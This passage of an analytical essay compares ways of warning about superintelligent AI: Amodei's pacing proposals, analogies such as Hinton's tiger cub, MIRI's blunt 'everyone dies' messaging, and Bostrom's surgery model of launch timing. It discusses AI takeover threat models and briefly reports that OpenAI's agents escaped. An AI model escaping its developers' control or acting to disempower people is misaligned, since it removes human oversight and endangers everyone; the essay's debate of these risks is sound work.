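Häggström had already answered the September essay with his own driving analogy. A car is traveling at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei suggests slowing to 50, although the driver needs to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that 50 was too generous and changed it to 85. He assumed that the point of no return was six generations of Claude away, so a 14-day delay for each would postpone it by 84 days.

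On the same assumption, the legally required waits Amodei wants would delay development by 360 to 540 days. That is close to the "extra year or two" that he said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could go on working with their older models, but the legal proposal, unlike the voluntary one, is of the right order of magnitude for his stated aim.

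In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Amodei's tone. He was most frustrated that Amodei felt obliged to open with AI's great potential and then asserted, with little argument, that all would be well if everyone did their job. Mowshowitz agreed with much of the legislation that followed.

### Tigers, gorillas, bombs, viruses and aliens

Bostrom, Ord and Amodei all describe humanity as immature. In his CBS interview of April 2025, Geoffrey Hinton instead made AI the immature one, comparing us to someone with a very cute tiger cub. He said you should worry unless you can be very sure that it won't want to kill you when it grows up.

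Other comparisons are common. Stuart Russell writes of the "gorilla problem": gorillas now survive only if humans let them, although few humans wish them any harm. Hinton has likened an AI takeover to nuclear war, in that every country would lose. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers the comparison to an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain the longer it is loose. In 2014 Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, asked whether we would shrug off a message from a superior alien civilization saying it would arrive in a few decades. These comparisons have different implications for who can act, how much time there is and what would help.

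| Comparison | Who can act | Time | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent | The adolescent, perhaps with adult help | A dangerous phase that ends | Restraint while growing up |
| Tiger cub | The owner, while the cub is small | Until the cub is grown | Tame it, cage it or give it up |
| Gorilla | The weaker species, but only before the stronger one exists | No second chance | Do not create a smarter species |
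| Nuclear weapons | Governments | A standoff that can last for decades | Treaties, inspections, deterrence |
| Engineered virus | Laboratories before release, almost nobody afterwards | Days matter | Containment and rapid response |
| Alien fleet | The aliens, while humans can only prepare | An arrival date that we cannot change | Urgent preparation |

People who want an international ban will like the nuclear comparison, because governments have limited nuclear weapons. The comparison to an alien fleet suits people who think superintelligence is coming whatever we do. It conveys urgency very well, but leaves out that humans are building superintelligence. Amodei's comparison to an "inevitable" rite of passage has the same defect.

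### Should anyone use analogies?

Some safety researchers want their colleagues to rely much less on analogies. An argument by analogy concludes that AI has a property because something similar has it. This holds only if the two are similar in the relevant ways, and critics think speakers usually pick the comparison that supports the conclusion they already hold. Someone who compares AI to a tiger cub, for example, could have chosen a golden retriever puppy, which is also a small, charming animal that grows up in a human home. The analogy gives listeners a vivid, detailed picture of future AI, though nobody has shown that the details are right. The critics would rather hear arguments about how developers train AI systems and how the systems behave.

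Defenders of these analogies reply that hardly anyone can think about something new without comparing it to something familiar, and that most of the public will not sit through a technical argument. They also say that an open analogy is more honest than a hidden one. A writer who avoids explicit comparisons but describes AI systems as growing up among us and learning our ways still makes the reader think of children, and an unstated comparison is harder to object to.

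Both sides could accept the practice of checking an analogy feature by feature. In several respects AI is like Hinton's tiger cub:

- Developers grow an AI system more than they design it, as Amodei also says, so they do not fully know what they will get.
- Good behavior while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong.
- It is useful and appealing now, which makes its owners reluctant to give it up.

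In others it is not:

- People have seen many adult tigers and know what they do. Nobody has seen a superintelligence.
- A tiger's instincts come from millions of years of hunting. AI systems learn from human writing, and developers can adjust them directly.
- A cub grows by itself if someone feeds it, whereas a company has to decide to train each stronger model.
- A grown tiger can kill its owner, but it can't copy itself or design a better tiger, and a neighbor with a rifle can stop it.

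The first two differences make the comparison too frightening, the third makes the danger look less avoidable than it is, and the last makes the comparison far too mild. Most of them don't weaken Hinton's warning, because he said only that one should worry unless one can be very sure. He doesn't have to show that AI is more like a tiger than a retriever, only that we can't yet tell which it is more like. Someone who used the cub to argue that AI will probably kill us would have to rely on the features that AI and the cub don't share.

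Some evidence suggests that metaphors influence opinions about policy. Psychologists have found that people who read about crime as a "virus" infecting a city were more inclined to favor rehabilitation, while those who read about it as a "beast" preying on the city were more inclined to favor punishment. Crime is a familiar problem, however, and metaphors might have more or less influence on opinions about something people have never experienced, such as superintelligent AI.

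### The public's own metaphors

Warnings compete with the pictures of AI that listeners already have. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...", surveying about a thousand people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted the 11,790 usable answers into twenty groups, first with software and then by hand.

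People most often compared AI to a tool or a brain (10 percent each), followed by a search engine (9 percent) and an assistant or a robot (8 percent each). Some of those who chose a robot mentioned the Terminator. Another 4 percent compared AI to a child and 2 percent to an animal, including one person who thought of a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous. The smallest of the twenty groups, with 57 people, compared it to a thief. No group compared AI to nuclear weapons or alien fleets.

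Over those sixteen months, comparisons to computers and search engines became less common, while comparisons to friends, teachers, assistants, children and gods became more common. Cheng and colleagues measured how human each metaphor made AI seem by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 percent. Warmth, which they measured by how close the wording was to words for qualities such as kindness and trust, rose by 41 percent. People who used warmer metaphors tended to trust AI more.

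The researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, which prompts people to describe its function rather than its dangers, so the answers probably understate how much people feared it. The survey also ended two years before OpenAI's agents escaped and Coxon resigned. Still, it suggests why the tiger cub might be a more effective warning to the public than a bomb or a fleet. Many Americans already thought of AI as friendly and able to learn, and Hinton's comparison lets them keep that impression while considering what AI will be like when it grows up.

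## The case for saying plainly that superintelligence would kill everyone

Hinton's tiger cub may or may not attack its owner when it grows up, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have little doubt that superintelligence would kill everyone. They want people who agree with them to say so. According to Collier's *More Was Possible*, Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but soon became more concerned about the dangers. Soares is now its president.

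Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, has a somewhat narrower thesis than its title. They claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly the present understanding of AI. Raemon (2025), defending the book on the forum LessWrong in *The title is reasonable*, points out that they don't confidently claim to know when this might happen, and that they have some hope for narrow AI systems that do biomedical research. MIRI has even written that it would be "tragic" if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI, but it wants people to wait until they know how to do so safely.

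### The argument from candor

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. Raemon has heard people accuse them of exaggerating, and replies that years of consistent writing show they mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. If they told an audience only that AI carries some risks, they would mislead it, much like the executives whose sensible phrasing Jacob Coxon complained about.

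In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says that many people at more diplomatic organizations agree with it in private but give the public a "watered-down version of the message". *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) gives examples. A speaker who is mainly worried about superintelligence says that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. Another, who thinks the danger is substantial, says that even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention because the stakes are so high. Soares would rather hear, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He calls the evasive statements cowardly, but he objects to their content and isn't asking anyone to be rude. A blunt speaker can still tell a senator that they don't have to agree.

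Politicians can only act on what they have heard, so a legislator who has heard only about bioweapons will presumably write a law about bioweapons. Politicians also build coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI expects this process to reduce AI legislation to ineffective compromises unless legislators understand that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their children.

Yudkowsky (2023) had made a similar argument in *TIME* magazine, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He respected the people who signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, but did not sign it himself because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. His proposal, reproduced in an Effective Altruism Forum thread of the same title, was an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would track all specialized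 chips sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He thought making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more.

It is hard to imagine a politician proposing any of this after a mild warning. Yudkowsky wrote that policymakers would agree to such a large request only if they realized that, under business as usual, "their own kids are going to die too". He was encouraged to hear that when people outside the industry first learned of the risk from superintelligent AI, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build it. He thought that people who reacted so sensibly deserved to know how bad the situation was, and that it would be wrong to tell them a six-month pause would fix it.

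Finally, people who speak plainly may make it easier for others to do so. MIRI thinks many people who know about the danger have discussed it only with insiders, and it asks them to talk to their friends and families too. Soares says some members of Congress praised the book in private, but that none would endorse it publicly. If each is waiting for the subject to become respectable, someone has to speak up first. MIRI says it aims to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of ideas people can discuss in politics without seeming extreme.

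The argument about honesty is the strongest part of the case, but it supports people saying what they believe, not everyone saying that everyone will die. It implies that someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent has a duty to say so. One researcher who commented on Soares's essay rejects the book's thesis but agreed that people should speak without shame. The researcher's own "obvious and sensible" position was that there is a real threat to humanity's survival and society should do more about it. Soares's list of courageous statements includes some that fit this view, such as calling the race to superintelligence "ridiculously risky".

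Drastic policies may not need a warning of near-certain death to justify them. In 2020 governments closed schools and borders over a disease that killed around 1 percent of the people it infected. But those measures were temporary, and voters could see the hospitals filling up. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a halt to last for decades, and voters would not see the danger as long as the halt worked.

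A commenter under the *TIME* article accepted that its plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 percent, but called it "absolutely insane" at below 20 percent. Rough arithmetic suggests that much of the disagreement is about whether the plan would work, as well as how likely doom is. Suppose that enforcing a halt adds ten percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. Counting only people alive now, the expected loss is 5 percent of them. If AI would otherwise have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, the halt is worth that loss if it has at least a one-in-four chance of preventing the disaster. At 99 percent, it needs only about a one-in-twenty chance. So a person with the lower estimate could still support the plan if they thought it was likely enough to work.

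### Does it help to sound sure?

Soares also thinks plain speech is more persuasive. He says people are good at picking up social cues, so if you act as though it is shameful to believe that AI will kill us all, they will tend to treat you accordingly. He recommends remembering that Nobel laureates, heads of AI labs and the most cited researchers in the field say there is a real problem. He suggests asking anyone who is dismissive what they know that those people don't.

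Soares cites as evidence a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest of them said only that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting in as little as three years. The guests had clearly misjudged the official. But the official already held the belief, so the story doesn't show that blunt speech would have persuaded someone who didn't.

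Soares's other main evidence is his own account of the praise that he and Yudkowsky collected for the book before it came out. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they had only a slight connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, mostly responded well too. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements are good evidence that serious people will publicly support a blunt book, but nobody sent the same people a hedged version, so we can't tell how much the bluntness helped.

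Soares and a friend also drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write the bill, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have passed. Soares noticed that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry, and concluded that they had never heard the real message. He thought that a bill asking for annual reports was bound to look "fishy" if its supporters believed everyone was going to die. He admits that the episode "didn't actually discriminate between our views".

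A critic in the discussion couldn't see who would have opposed the bill but supported a stronger one. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he said this might be hindsight. The critic also thought the Overton window in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive since he began meeting them in summer 2023, and that people who had spoken bluntly to members of Congress deserved some of the credit for the shift.

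This critic also thought it was a mistake to present a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener, who may then wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue. The critic preferred stating the concern plainly and acknowledging that parts of it may sound strange. Soares largely agreed. He had meant that people shouldn't dwell so much on whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent that an official hears only uncertainty, when both camps think the race is reckless.

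### Alarm and resignation

Saying that everyone will die can sound like giving up. Many readers thought Yudkowsky had given up when he announced on 1 April 2022 that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the announcement as "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity obviously would not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard", and that people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

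He defined dignity exactly, as a gain in humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds counts as one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 50 to 67 percent doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 percent also nearly doubles them, so it adds about the same dignity, although the first improvement saves humanity in about one more case out of six and the second in one more out of a thousand.

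From any given starting point, log odds rank projects in the same order as the probability of survival, since one rises whenever the other does. Yudkowsky used log odds to make small contributions feel more worthwhile, because he thought people would struggle to stay motivated if all their work moved the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%".

He therefore advised readers to keep trying. He rejected the idea that dignity meant accepting death, and wrote that anyone who fights a little longer earns a little more of it. He told readers not to run through the streets wailing, since that would make people associate the belief with those who can't control their emotions. He also told them not to lie to keep spirits up, because if good people lied, nobody could rely on what they said. He added that he had tried for years to avoid panicking people, and it hadn't particularly worked.

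*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objects to the framing of the "Death with Dignity" post more than to its forecast. It calls the framing "demotivating and depressing" and doubts that such a mindset would help its writer maximize the odds of survival. The "outs" in the title are the cards that could still win a game for a player who is losing. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* reads the same post as a remedy for despair. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, even if some actions would be better than others, and a goal they can reach may get them out of bed.

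Both readings are reasonable, and which is right may depend on the reader. The 2022 slogan names death as the outcome, so it was easy to take as resignation, and a person has to read the post to learn that it recommends effort. The title of the 2025 book is at least as frightening, but it is a better call to action because it begins with "If" and implies that people can live by not building superintelligence.

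### Objections to the probability

Many of the book's critics within AI safety think that superintelligence could kill everyone, but not that it almost certainly would. In the discussion under Raemon's post, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI systems, thought the authors were defending a probability above 98 percent. He called this unreasonably overconfident, given how strange and little understood current AI systems are. He thought a figure above 20 percent would be much easier to defend and would support many of the same conclusions, and he worried that thoughtful readers would reject the stronger claim.

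Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online supplement that they didn't mean the title to convey complete certainty. They compare themselves to someone who sees a friend lifting a vial of poison and shouts, "Don't drink that! You'll die!" A brilliant doctor might just save the friend, but nobody would expect the person shouting to mention that. This is a good defense of the wording, but it doesn't answer Nanda, who doubts that anyone knows the vial is that deadly.

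Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, objected to the phrase "current techniques". He expects that weaker AIs will be able to do a huge amount of research before anyone builds a superintelligence. If those AIs were trustworthy, they might find much better ways to align their successors, but the authors doubt that we could trust them. As Raemon summarizes the argument, an AI capable of months of open-ended research would have to pursue goals relentlessly, which would make it harder to keep obedient. Humans can't reliably grade alignment research even when other humans do it. And an AI that is good at thinking about how to align AIs to people will also have learned something about improving itself and manipulating people.

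Collier, who takes the risk from superintelligence seriously herself, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had barely updated their argument since 2008, although the technology had changed completely. In her view, their certainty depends on a sudden leap from weak AI to superintelligence, which they hardly defend. If progress is more gradual, she argues, researchers can learn from their failures with weaker systems. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a sudden leap. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025), a MIRI researcher's reply, adds that the AI in the book's own disaster story cannot improve itself much until humans have lost control. Harms compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers can learn a lot from earlier space missions but still get only one attempt.

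Harms is right that somebody will have to face the first AI capable of defeating humanity without having faced one before. But we can't infer from this how much practice on weaker AIs would help. If it would help a lot, disaster is far from certain, and if it would help very little, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right. Kraus, who reviewed the book for the legal and security publication Lawfare, also thought the case for doom rested on unsettled questions.

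Even some who reject the authors' confidence approve of their speaking up. Nanda thought the book was probably good on balance and its authors were acting reasonably given their beliefs. Raemon put the chance that everyone would die at only about 60 percent, and the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe at 80 percent, but still urged readers to buy the book.

### Objections to the tone

Other critics disliked the tone of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*, according to Wikipedia's article on the book. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but called it "such a chore to read". Scott Alexander, who also worries about AI, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that its story of an AI takeover resembled "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He also wished the book had said less about bombing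 the data centers of countries that defy a ban. He saw this as standard arms control, but knew that hostile critics would quote little else.

Collier was particularly annoyed by how Yudkowsky and Soares treat other researchers. They compare people who hope to align superintelligence using current methods to alchemists proclaiming grand principles for turning lead into gold. Harms concedes that MIRI can be abrasive about other people's hopes, but notes that Yudkowsky and Soares have repeatedly praised researchers who study the inner workings of AI. Raemon finds Yudkowsky forceful and dismissive in live conversation, but thinks the book doesn't have this fault.

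MIRI had expected some of this, and acknowledges in its strategy that officials may discount what it says, or stop inviting its staff, in the short term. It accepts that risk because it hopes to gain a reputation for straight talk, and because it thinks audiences are numb to politics as usual and know when someone is manipulating them. Raemon also doubts that anyone could "file off all the edges" and still have something that worked. But an abrasive person's admirers would find that convenient to believe, and a writer can surely call for a halt without comparing colleagues to alchemists, as Soares's own distinction between courage and rudeness suggests.

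*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the charge of alarmism in a chapter called "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist". Shariatmadari (2025), in the *Guardian*'s *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, quotes its argument that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimized and ignored, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. He replies that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, including one predicted by Yudkowsky. But he thinks a person can be overconfident and "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, similarly argues that when a book's main claim is that we are all going to die, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct.

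Reactions to the *TIME* article were similarly mixed. In the forum thread, someone reported sending it to four friends with no connection to AI or effective altruism. One struggled to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts and favored slowing down drastically. Another also wanted safeguards, but found the article "overwrought", especially since it left out some steps in the argument. These are only a few of one person's friends, but the second wanted safeguards despite disliking the tone, so an article may persuade readers even if it irritates them.

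### Calling for a halt or working quietly

When Alexander had grant money to give away, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of newer groups with better connections. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Like many people in AI safety, Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30 percent and looks for gradual improvements. People in this camp try to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay in the race, and study how AI systems acquire goals. They hope to decide on stronger measures later, when they understand the threat better and the public is more willing. Alexander says MIRI considers this approach hopelessly inadequate to the threat.

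According to Alexander, both sides say what they believe, and each also thinks its message is better public relations. The gradualists want to stay on good terms with companies, universities and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases.

People who prefer quiet work also worry about what a campaign to stop AI might do. One commenter compared the campaigners to leftists in Iran who confidently said that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should end. It did end, but the possible outcomes varied so much that the slogan was a poor guide. A badly designed halt could likewise leave the world worse off if it stopped only the most careful developers. After the *TIME* article, another commenter feared losing the trust of people who cared about alignment but also wanted to use AI to improve the world.

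Soares thinks this caution makes insiders leave out something important. In a post that Raemon copied into the discussion, he found it "weird" for people to say that the technology they are building has a 25 percent chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if somebody stopped them all. He argued that they could say so without resigning, and without hypocrisy if they thought they were more careful than the next company. A participant in the debate over his essay similarly said that many worried people would like AI development to stop if it could stop safely, but they doubt that it can, so outsiders only hear them say that stopping is naive.

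MIRI's supporters also argue from experience. Raemon says that Yudkowsky and Soares toned themselves down for about eight years because people told them they were bad at public relations. In their view, effective altruists then let OpenAI co-opt them, and OpenAI started a race that made the danger much worse. That may be a fair complaint about the quiet approach, but it doesn't show that speaking plainly would have prevented the race.

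Raemon thinks the radical and moderate approaches can help each other, as Martin Luther King and Malcolm X did. An official who finds a total shutdown too extreme may be more willing to listen to someone who asks only for serious international coordination. But this works only if the radicals' demand makes the moderates' goal look reasonable and officials can tell the two groups apart.

MIRI does not organize protests, though some of its staff attend them as individuals. Besides a shutdown, its 2024 strategy makes the more modest request that governments and AI labs build an "off-switch", meaning the plans, chip controls and international procedures they would need to halt dangerous development if they ever decided to. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by company employees two years later, asked for something similar, in wording Soares thought too soft. Some insiders have since become blunter,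 most visibly Coxon.

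## The case for calm weighing: Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book did much to spread the warning about superintelligent AI. In late 2023, three years before Coxon's resignation, he told the British online magazine UnHerd that people still needed to be slightly more concerned about AI. But concern had risen so quickly over the previous year that he feared it would overshoot the right level. AI might become "so stigmatised" that nobody could say anything positive about it, and governments might then ban it more or less permanently. He thought this "permafrost" was unlikely, but more likely than it had been a year earlier.

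Bostrom said in 2016 that never developing superintelligence would be a tragedy. In 2023 he added an argument about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If advanced biotechnology comes first, then nanotechnology, then AI, humanity has to survive three separate risks. If AI comes first and we survive it, it can help us with the other two. If each technology had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, humanity would have a 73 percent chance of surviving all three, but a 90 percent chance if AI came first and removed the other dangers. Bostrom admitted that the question is more complicated, because we also need time to prepare for AI.

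People who wanted faster progress were delighted, and one announced on social media that Bostrom had "FINALLY" repented. Mowshowitz's *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reproduces a longer transcript, in which Bostrom feared that public concern was "like a big wrecking ball" that nobody could control precisely. Asked whether he regretted his focus on risk, he said "Yeah", explaining that the subject was no longer neglected. The Daily Beast's opinion piece *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* called his remarks an "about-face" but also reported that he still thought concern was too low.

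Mowshowitz pointed out that Bostrom had spent about the first 80 percent of the interview warning about AI. Nearly everyone Mowshowitz knew who feared extinction also agreed that never building advanced AI would be tragic. Rob Bensinger of MIRI was glad that people in the field voiced that worry, but he thought society was far more likely to react too little than too much, and that reacting too little would do far more harm. Three years later, AI companies are still racing ahead, which so far supports Bensinger's view.

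### From the revolver to the operating table

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) turns the worry about too much fear into a formal argument about delay. Bostrom disagrees with writers who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play is safe, while humanity without superintelligence is not. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

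Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying on any given day. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. A sensible patient asks how risky the operation is, how good life would be afterwards, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

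The surgery comparison is a calmer way to talk about extinction than shouting at a friend who is about to drink poison. But it still has some urgency, because the daily death toll is also alarming and is a reason not to wait.

The comparison also makes people seem closer to death than they are. In Bostrom's own calculations, the average person has forty more years to live, not several months. A closer match would be a thirty-three-year-old in ordinary health considering an operation that might stop them from aging or might kill them the same day, and that person would probably take longer to decide than a dying patient.

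### How much risk is worth taking

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He estimates that without it, people would live about forty more years on average, by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. He then assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, and at that constant rate a person could expect to live for another 1,400 years or so.

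If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds as long as *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to about 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be about 67 percent. Even the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette passes the test if survivors can expect more than 48 years instead of 40.

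One reader objected that the model behind the 97 percent result gives the same score to Bostrom's gamble and to a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Bostrom says in a note that the risk could also stand for the share of people who die at launch. Almost nobody would accept the second plan, yet it is arguably better than the gamble, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model only calculates life expectancy, so it would be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable" because of it, and that killing some people deliberately may differ morally from letting technology progress. But a model that scores these two plans equally leaves out a lot of what people care about.

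### How long to wait

The choice is more realistic if humanity can wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of a disastrous launch falls by a fixed percentage each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. The best launch date is the one that gives people alive today the most expected years of life. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted on LessWrong includes these delays, among others:

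| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk of 20% at the start | Risk of 50% at the start | Risk of 80% at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

With a starting risk of 50 percent, the longest of these waits occurs when safety research progresses at the middle rate. If the research achieves very little, there is little point in waiting for it, and if it is very fast, the wait is soon over.

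The launch is still dangerous when the waiting ends. With progress of 10 percent a year, all three waits end when the risk has fallen to just under 19 percent. Another year would lower it by about two percentage points, which would improve everyone's chance of surviving the launch by a little over 2 percent. But about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, so launching is the better choice under the model.

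That 2.5 percent is too high. Bostrom assumes that one person in forty dies every year, because that constant rate gives people an average of forty more years to live. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly one person in 130. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so over the next few years only about a third as many people would die during a delay as he assumes. With the actual death rate, the eight-month wait becomes roughly a decade. His finding that a moderate risk justifies only a short delay therefore depends heavily on the simplified death rate.

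Changing other assumptions moves the launch date earlier or later. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, the optimal wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, it is best to launch at once. If people value each extra year less the longer they live, which makes them less willing to gamble the life they have, the optimal wait is 1.1 years. Even under that cautious assumption, the launch has a 17.9 percent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

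### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress steadily. Until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can test it and use it in their work. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, followed by slower progress once they have solved the easier problems.

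In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months after AGI arrives, then at 25 percent for a year, and then at 5 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, by which time the risk has roughly halved. If AGI is five years away and somebody can choose how fast to get there, the best plan in the model is to skip the five years entirely and then pause for the same 1.3 years, because a month of research achieves more once the system exists.

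Nobody can skip those five years, and Bostrom thinks the arrival date is hard to influence. He still sums up the lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before they scale it up and deploy it widely.

The slogan assumes that AI developers can pause. A LessWrong reader called the plan "the Tokyo Drift strategy", after a film about street racing, comparing it to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last possible second. Bostrom observes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could not pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead. He would most like the leader to use whatever lead it has to take precautions, since such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He also mentions a short agreement between the United States and China to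 suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers are idle.

He is warier of longer pauses, and this part of his analysis bears most directly on tone. The fear of a permafrost appears in the paper as the fear of a "permaban", a moratorium that is meant to be brief but never ends. Bostrom compares the danger to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water and keeps thinking "not today". He thinks a moratorium that officials adopt for practical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one that grows out of a political movement against AI and stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence. If he is right, people who frighten the public to win a pause may get one that they can't end.

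This is plausible, but the paper doesn't support it with cases or data. The practical route could also fail, because officials might never adopt a moratorium if nobody demands one. Bostrom allows that even a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for example by making increased funding for safety research look like a reasonable compromise.

### Who is on the operating table

All of these results depend on the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom narrows it to people alive now. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills about eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. In 2014 he argued from the impersonal perspective, which also counts possible future people.

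Bostrom wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he would not argue that the narrower view is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories have votes, and he wanted to know what this member would vote for. He had also planned to analyze the impersonal perspective, but dropped it because the paper was getting too long, and he says he may never return to it.

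The best delay is much longer if future generations count. One commenter programmed the model and supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay grows from eight months to eleven years. The risk is then about 6 percent, compared with 19 percent after eight months. People could still expect to live for 1,008 more years, down from 1,120.

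Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival would wait even longer. The main risk of waiting would then be that something else wipes us out first. If the chance of that is one in a thousand each year, and a successful superintelligence would remove it, the same model gives a delay of about 29 years. Bostrom notes in the paper that his earlier work showed that even very long delays can be best on this impersonal view if they lower existential risk.

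The calm tone of the calculation hides a moral choice that determines much of the answer. Two people who agree on every fact about AI and weigh the risks with equal care can still arrive at delays of eight months and 29 years if they make that choice differently.

### Replies to the surgery comparison

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation, whereas Bostrom's model works like a social planner who schedules everyone's surgery by adding up years of life. People also want things the model leaves out, such as for the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that patients make the final decision but may still want someone to work out the odds, and that one can calculate what would serve people's interests without settling who should decide. He added that the actual decision would probably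 not come from a morally ideal process.

That is a fair defense of the calculation, but the comparison with surgery still fails. Surgery on a consenting adult is acceptable largely because the person who takes the risk has agreed to it and stands to benefit. Launching superintelligent AI would put billions of people with different interests at risk together. As Bostrom shows, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while a healthy child does better to wait. A failed launch would kill them all. Bostrom had said in the UnHerd interview that everyone would be exposed to the risk "whether they want it or not" and should therefore share in the benefits. Sharing the benefits would compensate people for the risk, but they still wouldn't have been asked to agree to it.

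Häggström makes the same point much more forcefully. He finds it "shockingly elitist" that the paper does not mention consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would call the question crazy rather than name a percentage.

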